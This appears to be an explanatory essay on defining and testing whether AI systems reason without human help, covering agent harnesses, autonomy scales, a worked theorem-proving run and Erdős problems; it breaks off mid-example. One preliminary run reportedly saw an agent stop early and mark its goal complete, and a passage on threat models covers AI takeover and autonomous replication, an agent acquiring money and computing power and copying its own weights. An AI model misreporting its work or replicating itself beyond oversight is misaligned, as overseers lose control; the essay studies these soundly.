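# Can an AI system reason without human help? How to define and test self-sufficiency

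## What it means to say an AI reasons without human help

An artificial intelligence (AI) system reasons without human help if it works out a correct result and no person assists it. Researchers and companies now often make this claim, above all about mathematics and software, where other people can check the result. The claim depends on what the speaker counts as the system, when the work began and ended, and which of the many things people do around an AI system count as help. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a deliberately incomplete conjecture that AI tools will soon accomplish some research-level tasks at some expense, with "some level of human supervision", at some success rate and to some standard of quality. The conjecture leaves the level of supervision unspecified, along with the other details, so two people who assume different levels are making different claims, even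 if they use the same words.

### Models, training and reasoning

The systems in question are built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. The model is a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine the output. During training, an algorithm sets the weights automatically by running examples through the network and adjusting the weights to reduce errors in the output.

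The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, which for a language model are mostly text that people wrote. Post-training then refines the model, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's outputs, making similar ones more likely, and penalises others. Sometimes the reward reflects what people say they prefer. For mathematics and code, developers can instead use verifiable rewards, where a program compares an answer with the known one or runs the code against tests.

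Even when nobody intervenes while an AI system produces a result, the result depends on people who wrote the training text and chose the training problems and rewards. Few would call this help with a particular task, though that judgment is less clear if the training text included worked solutions to very similar problems.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives high up until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The non-reasoning model immediately answered that it was a sugar cube, then fitted an explanation to each line (the cube looks dark once it is in the coffee). The reasoning model took the lines one at a time and considered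 a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. It rejected the pencil and the candle because height and drowning have little to do with how people make or use them, and chose coffee beans.

The extra steps take computing time, and some chains of thought are repetitive or unproductive. But the method requires no person after the question is entered, and it works well on problems with checkable steps. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

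### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only returns text. To run a calculation or open a file, it needs a harness, the program around the model that prompts it, gives it tools and memory, and combines its attempts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) sets out the basic mechanism in its simplest form, as a loop in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out the action the model proposed, observes the result, and repeats.

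The word "agent" is less precise than the formula implies. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition and compared two companies' versions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. Because OpenAI's definition already assumes independence, calling a system an agent doesn't establish how much help it gets.

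The harness matters here because it does work that a person would otherwise do. Someone using a chatbot to write code reads the reply, tries it, pastes back the error message and asks for another attempt. A harness can do all of that unattended. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that writes proofs for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. A driver program finds unproved lemmas (statements that serve as steps towards larger results) and passes each one to a model, which drafts a proof. If Coq rejects the draft, a second model-based agent uses the error message to try to repair it, and the cycle repeats until Coq accepts the proof or the attempts run out. Once a person had started it, Aria proved 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours of model time without further human help.

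That is about as clear as such claims get, partly because the lemmas had already been stated formally and a program could check every answer. Most research problems are less precisely stated and harder to check.

### One proof from start to finish

A run is one attempt at a task, from when the system receives the task to when it returns a result. An intervention is anything a person does during a run that can change the result, such as a hint, a correction, an approval or a restart.

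*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full record of how an agent proved a set of theorems about attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different positions in its input. One theorem sets a lower bound on how many heads a simple one-layer model needs to represent a function that gives a yes or a no for each string of bits. The agent showed that each head contributes a ratio of two linear expressions whose denominator is always positive. Multiplying the sum of these ratios through by the denominators gives a polynomial that has the same sign as the sum everywhere and a degree no higher than the number of heads. The number of heads therefore can't be smaller than the threshold degree, which is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign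 matches the function.

People contributed to this work at several points, starting well before the run, when they set the problem. It grew out of an experiment in which the parity of a number (whether it is odd or even) was hard to read from single heads but easy to read from several together. The researchers put considerable effort into turning that observation into a precise question about a fixed model. Setting the problem is usually a substantial contribution. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took most of the questions in *First Proof*, a set of ten research questions for testing AI systems, from lemmas in larger works, and they note that identifying such lemmas as the crucial steps takes significant effort in itself.

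People also wrote the prompt, and its wording mattered. In preliminary runs, the researchers gave the agent (OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness called Codex) only its goal. It made little progress, stopped early and marked the goal as complete. The researchers then adapted a longer prompt published by OpenAI, which told the agent to persist and to try genuinely different lines of proof. They added criteria for an acceptable answer, but not the expected results.

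The agent worked for about nine and a half hours without any human intervention, including hints, lemmas or corrections. It made 949 tool calls, kept a list of thirteen families of approaches, and dropped ideas that failed on small cases. Parts of the record are unimpressive because the agent spent long stretches monitoring stalled searches and repeated one wrong explanation before correcting it.

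Other teams have been less strict about hints. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said it had run an internal model on the First Proof questions "with limited human supervision". People suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts, and asked it to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it. For some problems, OpenAI presented the attempt that people judged best out of a few.

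A person who chooses among a system's attempts may be helping it a great deal. Suppose a system proves a certain kind of lemma one time in five. In five independent attempts, it has about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once. If a mathematician reads all five and publishes a successful one, the system's success rate appears to be 67 per cent instead of 20, and the difference is due to the mathematician. Viswanathan and colleagues disclose a milder version of this problem. They describe a run that had no access to an earlier one, which had already produced their results. The earlier run didn't help the agent, but it had shown the researchers that the question was within the agent's reach.

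After the run, the researchers checked the core results by having the agent translate them into Lean, a language in which a small program can verify every step of a proof. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the researchers intended, so an expert compared the two. People do more of the work when no such program checks the proof. OpenAI at first thought its answer to the second First Proof question was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Codex wrote the first draft of the paper on the run, and the human authors selected the theorems, revised the results sections and wrote the account of the method.

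The number of human interventions in a run depends on where the run is taken to start and stop, as with one theorem in the paper. The researchers wanted a function that needs strictly more heads than its threshold degree. The agent had not produced one, so they asked for it in a single line, and it returned an example on 128 bits with no further input. Over later turns they asked it to explain its candidates and find smaller ones, which led to the ten-bit function they published. There were no interventions if the run is only the first turn, but there were several if it is the whole search, and the published example is partly a result of them.

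Two readers could agree on every line of this record and still disagree about whether the agent proved the lower bound by itself. One might say it did, because nobody told it anything between the prompt and the answer, while the other might say it didn't, because people found the question, fixed the model, learned from failed runs how to keep the agent working, and decided which theorems were worth having. They disagree about which contributions count, so more detail from the log wouldn't settle the question. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers of First Proof, raised the same problem in Scientific American when she asked how anyone is to judge the human and AI shares of a result once people are involved.

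Published claims often shift between the two readings. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits Aletheia, a mathematics agent, with the whole research process behind a paper, "without any human intervention", but also reports that the research team gave Aletheia the calculation to do. Both statements can be true if intervention means something done during a run. But a reader who takes "the whole research process" to include deciding what to work on will wrongly believe that Aletheia chose the calculation.

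### Ability, permission and desirability

A system's ability to work without help is separate from its permission to do so. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare such a system to an employee who can do a job alone but still has to ask for approval first. They rate what an agent can do and what it may do on separate scales, and describe a data engineering agent that their company deliberately allows to do less than it can. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a system is designed to act without its user, and treat it as a decision that developers make. A weak agent may therefore have more autonomy than a capable one, if the weak agent's task is simple enough to leave running and the capable agent must consult its user before every action.

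A log full of approvals doesn't show that the system needed them, because the rules may have required it to ask. To find out, researchers can remove the requirement and check whether the results are still as good. A log without approvals doesn't show ability either, since the system may have worked unsupervised and failed. Restrictions can even make a test of ability better. Viswanathan and colleagues switched off web search so that their agent could not look up existing solutions, a sensible precaution because other researchers were publishing closely related theorems at about the same time.

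Whether a system should work without people is a separate question about risk and responsibility. Feng and colleagues point out that accountability becomes harder to trace as agents act more independently, and they cite researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Someone can accept that argument and still want to know what a given system can do alone. Showing that a system needs no help is also not a reason to stop supervising it. The discussion below covers only ability.

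Judging whether an AI system reasons without human help first requires a definition that the system could fail to meet in a test, and then a rule for which human contributions count as help. Researchers can then measure how much help a system needs and test it without human intervention. The harder technical questions that follow are whether a system can find its own errors, stay reliable over long tasks, learn without human data or grading, and choose problems worth solving.

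## Choosing a definition of self-sufficiency that can be tested

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Roboticists have long used "autonomy" for two properties that a test has to distinguish. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), call one of them self-sufficiency, "the capability of an entity to take care of itself", as when a person can live independently. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, the sense in which a political district is called autonomous. The two correspond roughly to ability and permission, and a machine can have either without the other.

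NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A failure would have been very expensive and NASA didn't fully trust the rovers' more advanced abilities, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, as opposed to over-trust, which is giving a machine more freedom than its competence justifies. Counting how often the engineers stepped in would have made the rovers look less capable than they were.

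A claim about reasoning without help depends on self-sufficiency, but defining that as the ability to "take care of itself" is too loose to test. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that no machine or person is competent in every situation, while even a very simple machine looks autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A thermostat keeps a room warm without help but may not work outdoors in Antarctica. They conclude that self-sufficiency is "always relative to a situation". A developer who can choose the situation can therefore make almost any machine pass a test of self-sufficiency.

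Definitions also differ over who sets the goal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites NASA's definition of autonomy as the ability to function independently to achieve goals. It adopts a stricter model from 1990, in which a system at the first level achieves goals that others set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. A rover that drove itself to a rock chosen by engineers would meet NASA's definition but fall short of the third level. So would the agent that proved the theorems about attention heads, since researchers gave it the problem. The ability to choose problems should be tested separately. If a definition of self-sufficiency included it, a system that solved every problem it was given but didn't choose its own would fail, and we wouldn't learn from that result how well it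 solves problems.

### What a level of autonomy records

Many researchers rank systems on a scale instead of classifying them as self-sufficient or not. Morris and others published an influential scale in 2023, summarised by Lassiter and Bent, that names its levels after the AI's role. Feng and colleagues name theirs after the user's role. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, ranks systems by how much people intervene in the scientific process.

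| Level | Morris and others: role of the AI | Feng and colleagues: role of the user | King: work the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Only the calculations and searches that people request |
| 1 | Tool | Operator | One bounded task, such as analysing data |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator | Several linked tasks, with repeated human selection or approval |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant | Experiments and analysis within a question that people have fixed |
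| 4 | Expert | Approver | A research programme within a broad field that people have set |
| 5 | Agent | Observer | Finding important problems and pursuing them without human intervention |

The columns don't match exactly, and even the words they share differ in meaning. At Level 2 of the Morris ladder, "consultant" refers to an AI that advises a person, but at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scheme it refers to a person who advises an AI.

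Feng and colleagues take one agent through all five of their levels, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. The user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. At Level 1 the user plans the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. At Level 3 the agent drafts the plan and asks the user which areas to read about in more depth. At Level 4 it consults the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for instance because a database requires a password. At Level 5 it returns a finished report with its own data analysis, and the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off switch.

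The agent's ability is identical in all five cases, so the level can't be evidence of it. The level describes a deployment, meaning the way someone has set the agent up to work. If the Level 5 report turned out to be nonsense, the agent would still be at Level 5. Feng and colleagues also compare a Level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a Level 4 agent that fails to, but would succeed if a user gave one simple approval. They make the comparison to show that the two carry similar risks. The two may also be equally able, if the approval gave the second agent no information and only let it continue. (The same paper proposes an "assisted evaluation", which assigns levels by how much help an agent needs to succeed and so measures something closer to ability than to design.)

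King says his levels don't measure intelligence or scientific merit. He wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability and reliability, since a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. In 2009, King and his colleagues described their robot scientist Adam, which formed hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probabilities of the hypotheses based on the results. People had chosen the field and the equipment, so Adam fits King's description of Level 3 fairly well. A language model of 2026 can do many kinds of work that Adam could not, but it works at Level 1 if a biologist uses it only to find papers.

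A single level also hides differences between the parts of a job. Bradshaw and colleagues report that a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems of military systems and told the department to abandon the debate. One reason was that a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and people and machines may share each of them differently. The same is true of research. In the work on attention heads, nobody intervened in the main proof search, but people set the problem beforehand and selected the theorems afterwards. A single level for the paper would conceal that the search would rank higher on any of these scales than the whole project.

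Two other schemes come closer to measuring ability. Besides their ladder of roles, Morris and others grade performance against skilled adults: a "competent" system does at least as well as the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A judge can measure this by giving people and the system the same tasks. According to Lassiter and Bent, Morris and others also require only that a system could replace human labour, not that anyone deploys it, because law, ethics or safety may keep a capable system out of use. They are right to separate ability from permission. However, the performance grades don't limit the help a system receives, so it could reach the 90th percentile with an expert correcting its drafts.

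Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the car industry's levels of driving automation, in a scheme that Lassiter and Bent also set out. They define "full autonomy" as the ability to perform all tasks without oversight or control, which combines performance with absence of help. But nobody can test a system on all tasks, and the lower levels mix what the system can do with what its user has to do. At Level 2, for example, the system handles a range of tasks while the user stays ready to take over.

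### Whether numerical gates can be measured

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace such descriptions with numbers. (The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract.) Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, planning, memory and self-revision. The index is a weighted geometric mean of these scores, and each level also has minimum scores, called gates, that a system must clear. The minimum autonomy score is 0.6 for what Chojecki calls self-improving AI (AAI-2), 0.75 for "Baby AGI" (AAI-3) and 0.9 for full AGI (AAI-4). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

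The autonomy score starts from a(t), the number of uninterrupted actions that the system takes on task t, and a cap H that the evaluator chooses:

raw autonomy = the average over all tasks of min(a(t)/H, 1)

Suppose the cap is 100 actions. An agent that takes 100 actions on every task and solves none gets a raw score of 1, while an agent that solves every task in ten actions gets 0.1. The axis measures how long a system keeps going without interruption, not whether its work is right. Chojecki recommends also reporting the share of tasks completed without human intervention, which is much closer to what a judge needs, but that share doesn't enter the score. Other axes count success, so the first agent wouldn't reach a high level overall, but the second could still miss one because it finished too quickly.

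The evaluator then rescales the raw score with two anchors, a lower one L (such as the result of a well-tuned single agent) and an upper one U (such as the result of an expert team):

autonomy = (raw score − L)/(U − L), with results below 0 or above 1 cut off

A raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.83 with anchors of 0.2 and 0.8, which clears the AAI-3 gate. With anchors of 0.4 and 0.9 it becomes 0.6, which is only enough for AAI-2. Chojecki asks evaluators to publish their anchors and keep them fixed for the life of a leaderboard. That allows fair comparisons within one leaderboard, but calling a system "AAI-3" has no definite meaning without the anchors. The choice of anchors matters even more because a system at or below the lower anchor scores zero on that axis, and the index is a geometric mean, so a single zero makes the whole index zero.

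Other gates have similar gaps. AAI-3 requires a minimum self-improvement coefficient, defined as the gain in the index for each unit of resources spent, but Chojecki leaves the evaluator to choose the minimum and publish it in advance. The resources include operators' time, so the coefficient alone can't show whether the system or its operators produced the gain. A separate axis for self-revision handles this better, because it compares the system with a frozen copy and gives less credit for changes that people proposed or checked. The gate for AAI-1 can't be applied as written, because it requires a value of at least "3 tools" on the tool axis, where the formula gives a score between 0 and 1.

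The most testable part of the scale is a condition for AAI-2 called maintenance closure. The system has to keep at least 80 per cent of its baseline index for seven days, without anyone patching it, while the evaluator changes interfaces and updates software libraries. An evaluator would still have to decide how large the changes should be and what counts as a patch, but a system could clearly fail the test. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, which can't show whether two evaluators would place the same real system at the same level.

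### A population of AIs that could outlive people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, proposed a far stricter definition in January 2026. It applies to a population of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure they need, including their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots to build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves until they reached hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died. She intends this as a minimum, so the AIs wouldn't have to be able to train more capable successors, though she expects that they could.

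The AIs would first have to avoid powering down. If their hardware resembled today's, robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. The AIs could easily make more copies at first by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more would fit on the same hardware. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power sources. Over longer periods they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms, and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. Cotra thinks all this would require new science well beyond what people know, and she wrote that existing AIs clearly lacked the abilities to do it.

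Cotra offered the definition partly because she finds "AGI" too easy to water down. Commentators were arguing that a recent model already qualified, while she could name useful things it couldn't do, such as manage a profitable vending machine. The definition is also relevant to her work on the risk that AIs might take over the world. AIs that killed every person before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too, so they would have to reach this milestone first to survive. However, she thinks AIs could plausibly take control earlier, while still depending on people for physical work.

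Cotra's criterion depends on deployment as well as ability, unlike the performance grades of Morris and others. Suppose AIs could run every power station but companies still employed people to do it. If everyone died, the AIs might not be able to build and deploy robots before the electricity failed, in which case the AI population would not be self-sufficient. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage for forecasting, because she expects companies to automate within a couple of years once AIs can do the work. It is a drawback for judging ability, since a population could fail the test just because a company had kept its staff. NASA's rovers similarly did less than they could because engineers kept control.

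Nobody can run the test. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and a few people still do some jobs, but nobody knows how replaceable those people are. A judge can test some of the abilities that make up self-sufficiency and count the jobs that still need people, but the final verdict would be a forecast.

### How far away that population is

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes about technology for Understanding AI, puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

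Lee's scepticism comes largely from reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had written about Starship, a company whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed to need no technological breakthrough, so he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of repairs, human maintenance and thin profit margins.

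Lee doubts that humanoid robots are close to replacing people, partly because of their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. Picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra answers that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that poor control software probably limits them more than poor bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing bodies useful. The objection about hands is Lee's weakest, because he later concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

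Repair is a stronger one. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra asks whether he would extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once production grows, but says that reliability doesn't improve on a schedule. Ten years ago Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to remove the remaining errors.

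Whether Cotra's forecast is plausible depends on how many robots self-sufficiency requires. If manufacturers made 10,000 this year and doubled output annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra says an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which fits her forecast if the early robots last. Lee's figure of at least 100 million would take too long to reach, even if no robots broke down.

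Cotra also thinks very intelligent AIs might bypass ordinary robots by directing laboratory research to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that sufficiently capable AIs would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades because nobody knows how to manufacture anything that heals like a finger. This possibility is hard to rule out or test because it depends on technology that doesn't exist.

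The last objection concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and only the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra adds that more generally intelligent AIs could learn the rest as people do, through reading and trial and error.

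The first reply works best for chip factories, where demand is enormous. The moderator, Clara Collier, points out that the chips depend on thousands of other products whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle their production, so her case relies mainly on the second reply, that AIs will learn unfamiliar work quickly. The AIs would also have to do so before their existing chips and power stations wore out.

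Cotra thinks weaker milestones, based on how many people an AI population still needs and how skilled they have to be, will be more useful to policymakers. She describes a population that relies on a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee agrees that such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a material comes from a particular mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine. Cotra guesses that today's AI population also needs tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole production chain and track this number as it falls, which would replace an untestable criterion with a number they could at least estimate every year.

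Lee and Cotra would both watch how quickly humanoid robots improve and multiply, but they would interpret some evidence differently. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with companies still hiring people for the rest. He would see rapid automation with few humanoid robots as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would count any automation that covered more of the production chain as progress towards self-sufficiency.

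A population of AI systems could have 99 per cent of its work automated and still be far from self-sufficient. Suppose its survival depends on 100 separate jobs, each with a 99 per cent chance of getting done for a year without people. If the failures are independent and any one of them is fatal, the chance of surviving the year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. This estimate is too pessimistic, because a real industry has spare parts and second chances.

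### Why reasoning is not enough

According to Cotra, Lee wouldn't be surprised if AIs had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He still gives the whole milestone less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, so most of his doubt has little to do with reasoning. AIs could reason very well and still stop working when the power failed, if they had no robots to restore it.

Bacteria copy themselves without reasoning, but AIs that run on chips would need to reason to do so, because their hardware doesn't grow or heal and they would have to diagnose new faults and replace the knowledge of people who had died. Strong evidence that AIs can't solve unfamiliar problems unaided would therefore count heavily against AIs having reached Cotra's milestone. However, the absence of a self-sufficient AI population is no evidence that a system had help with a proof.

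Researchers who test for dangerous abilities have used a lower threshold called autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI agent starts with a server, internet access, a copy of its own weights and some money. It has to earn more than it spends, buy computing power, install working copies of itself and adapt to ordinary changes, such as a website closing or a bank tightening its checks. The agent still depends on people to run the power stations and cloud services, and it may pay contractors to do what it can't. Evaluators can test small parts of this ability, for example by asking an agent to open a cloud account or install a model from sparse instructions. An agent that fails these easy tasks is very probably below the threshold, but one that passes them may still be unable to earn more than it spends or handle a serious obstacle.

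### A definition in four parts

These definitions differ mainly in what they leave unspecified. A testable definition has to specify in advance the set of tasks, the inputs that people may provide, the period during which people do not otherwise intervene, and the required success rate. A system is self-sufficient in that sense if it reaches the success rate on those tasks over that period with only the permitted inputs from people.

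The task description has to include the standard of correctness and the verifier, which is the person, program, proof checker or model that decides whether a result is correct. The list of permitted inputs covers what people supply both before and during a run. Whether it should include teachers and published literature is a separate question. The success rate is the unaided success rate, the share of tasks the system completes correctly with no intervention. Permission isn't one of the four parts, because a system that normally has to ask for approval can take the test with that rule switched off.

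| Definition | Tasks | Permitted inputs | Period | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, Level 5 | Whatever the user requests | The request and an off switch | None given | None given |
| King, Level 3 | Experiments on one fixed question | The objective, the available actions and their limits | None given | None given |
| Chojecki, maintenance closure | A set of tests that the evaluator chooses | A fixed budget of resources, with no human patches | 7 days | 80 per cent of the system's own baseline index |
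| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Earning money, buying computing power and installing copies | A server, the internet, the system's weights, some money and anything on sale | None given | None given |
| Cotra, self-sufficient population | Keeping the AI industry running and growing | Whatever machines and materials people leave behind | Until physical limits | No figure, but the population must not die out |

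Only Chojecki's condition has a number in both of the last two columns. Its success rate is relative, so passing shows that a system is stable without people, but not that it performs well. For example, a weak system with an index of 0.10 passes if it still has 0.08 a week later.

The four parts can change a verdict considerably, as this invented example shows. Kestrel is an agent that writes proofs in the proof language Lean, and its developer wants to announce that it proves lemmas without human help.

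The first version of the test uses 200 lemmas that mathematicians wrote and stated in Lean after Kestrel's training ended. Kestrel may use those statements, Lean's standard library and Lean's error messages. It has three hours for each lemma, and nobody may intervene during that time. Between lemmas, a technician clears its memory and starts the next run. The developer sets the pass mark at 80 per cent. Kestrel proves 176 of the 200 lemmas, or 88 per cent, and passes.

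The second version changes only the period. Kestrel gets the same 600 hours, but in one stretch of 25 days during which nobody may touch it. At the end of the ninth day, its log files fill the disk and it stops, with 61 lemmas proved. A technician could clear the disk in two minutes, but that would be an intervention. Kestrel's success rate is about 31 per cent, and it fails the test.

A third version goes back to three-hour runs but gives Kestrel each lemma in ordinary mathematical English. Kestrel has to write the formal statement itself, and an expert checks it after the run. It states 120 lemmas correctly and proves 104 of those, which is 52 per cent of all the lemmas, so it fails again.

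The developer's announcement is true of the first version and false of the other two. Kestrel failed in the second version because no one did two minutes of routine maintenance, which involved no mathematics, and in the third because no expert turned an idea into a precise statement. A judge who cares only about reasoning could fairly allow restarts if the rule is set before the test begins. Letting people supply the formal statements is harder to defend if the claim is about mathematics in general, because writing them is part of the mathematics.

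## Deciding which human contributions count as help

Real claims of self-sufficiency involve more human contributions than the Kestrel example. People supply an AI system's training data, design its rewards, choose and word its problems, build its harness, give it hints, select among its attempts, and check and write up its results. If all of that counts as help, no AI system has ever reasoned without it, but if none of it counts, a system can pass the test by copying out a mathematician's proof.

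### The removal test

A judge can test a contribution by removing it and running the system again. If the system does just as well, the contribution didn't help. If it does worse, the judge can replace the person with a fixed program that somebody wrote before seeing the task. For example, a harness can return error messages to a model as well as a person can, so that job can go inside the system boundary, which separates the AI system from human help. But if a person notices that a lemma is false and suggests a weaker one, the suggestion counts as help because no general script could have supplied it.

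The replacement has to be general because a program that contained the missing lemma would pass the test even though its author had done the mathematics. The judge also needs several runs. If an agent succeeds half the time with or without a hint, comparing one run with the hint to one without it has a one in four chance of making the hint look essential. And if either of two hints is enough alone, removing one at a time makes both look useless.

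| Contribution | Reason to count it | Reason not to count it | How to remove or replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | It may contain the answer | People learn from books too | Use problems that nobody had solved when training ended |
| Reward design | Developers can tune rewards to a particular test | The same rewards cover thousands of tasks | Fix the rewards before choosing the problems |
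| Choice and wording of the problem | A good question can be much of the research | Exam candidates don't write their own questions | Use a whole published list, as worded |
| Harness and tools | Designers can build in a strategy for the task | The harness runs without a person | Use one general harness for every task |
| Hints during the run | A hint can supply the missing step | Some hints only tell the system to continue | Leave them out, or send the same prompts automatically |
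| Selection among attempts | The person recognises the right answer | A program can sometimes do so | Take the first answer, or let a proof checker choose |
| Checking and writing up | Checkers may repair mistakes | Mathematicians' papers also go to referees | Judge the unedited output |

### Training data and rewards

Training data is the hardest of these to remove. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and in 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them on a website. The site's "open" label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one.

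In December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that several of Aletheia's correct answers already existed. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered Problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing. The team searched the logs and concluded that Aletheia hadn't copied these solutions during the run, but it could have absorbed them in training, a danger the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

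Retraining a model without the relevant pages would be very expensive, and perhaps nobody would know which pages to leave out. Testers can instead use problems that nobody had solved when training ended. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, tracks 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. People or AI systems had solved 17 of them by late October. The models that Epoch AI had tested had published knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training text ends) no later than June, before any of the solutions. A model is therefore very unlikely to have read a recognised solution, but it could still have read another forgotten remark like the one from 1981.

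A judge can reasonably treat general mathematical knowledge as education and count a solution to the test problem, or to a nearly identical one, as help. Training rewards are usually less of a concern because they contain no solutions to the test problems, but they become help if developers keep adjusting them until a model passes a particular test. Removing human examples from training, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero, tests the stronger claim that a system can learn without them.

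### Choosing and wording the problem

A person who chooses a problem may steer the system towards what it does well, even without supplying any steps of the answer. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a broader paper on Aletheia, says that successes on research problems are rare and that finding them may require a good sense of what AI can do. The Erdős sweep mostly removed this form of help, because the team gave Aletheia every open problem on the site instead of picking promising ones.

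Aletheia returned 212 answers that had passed its own checks. Mathematicians could mark 200 of them as right or wrong, and 137 of those were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had intended. The remaining 50 answered a different version of the question, often a trivial one.

These misreadings most often occurred because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions used on Bloom's site, so it picked the wrong meaning of a technical term. A developer could attach those definitions to every problem. This would pass the removal test because the definitions are one fixed text for the whole list.

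Other problems need an expert. The site had copied Problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but its wording in the paper was flawed. The team learned this only by consulting outside mathematicians after Aletheia had correctly solved the problem as written.

### A suspected hint: Erdős Problem 728

The best-known dispute over human help with an Erdős problem began with similarly unclear wording. Problem 728 asks how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! k!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Without further restrictions, the question is trivial. If b = n, then k = a and the two products are equal, so the gap has no upper limit.

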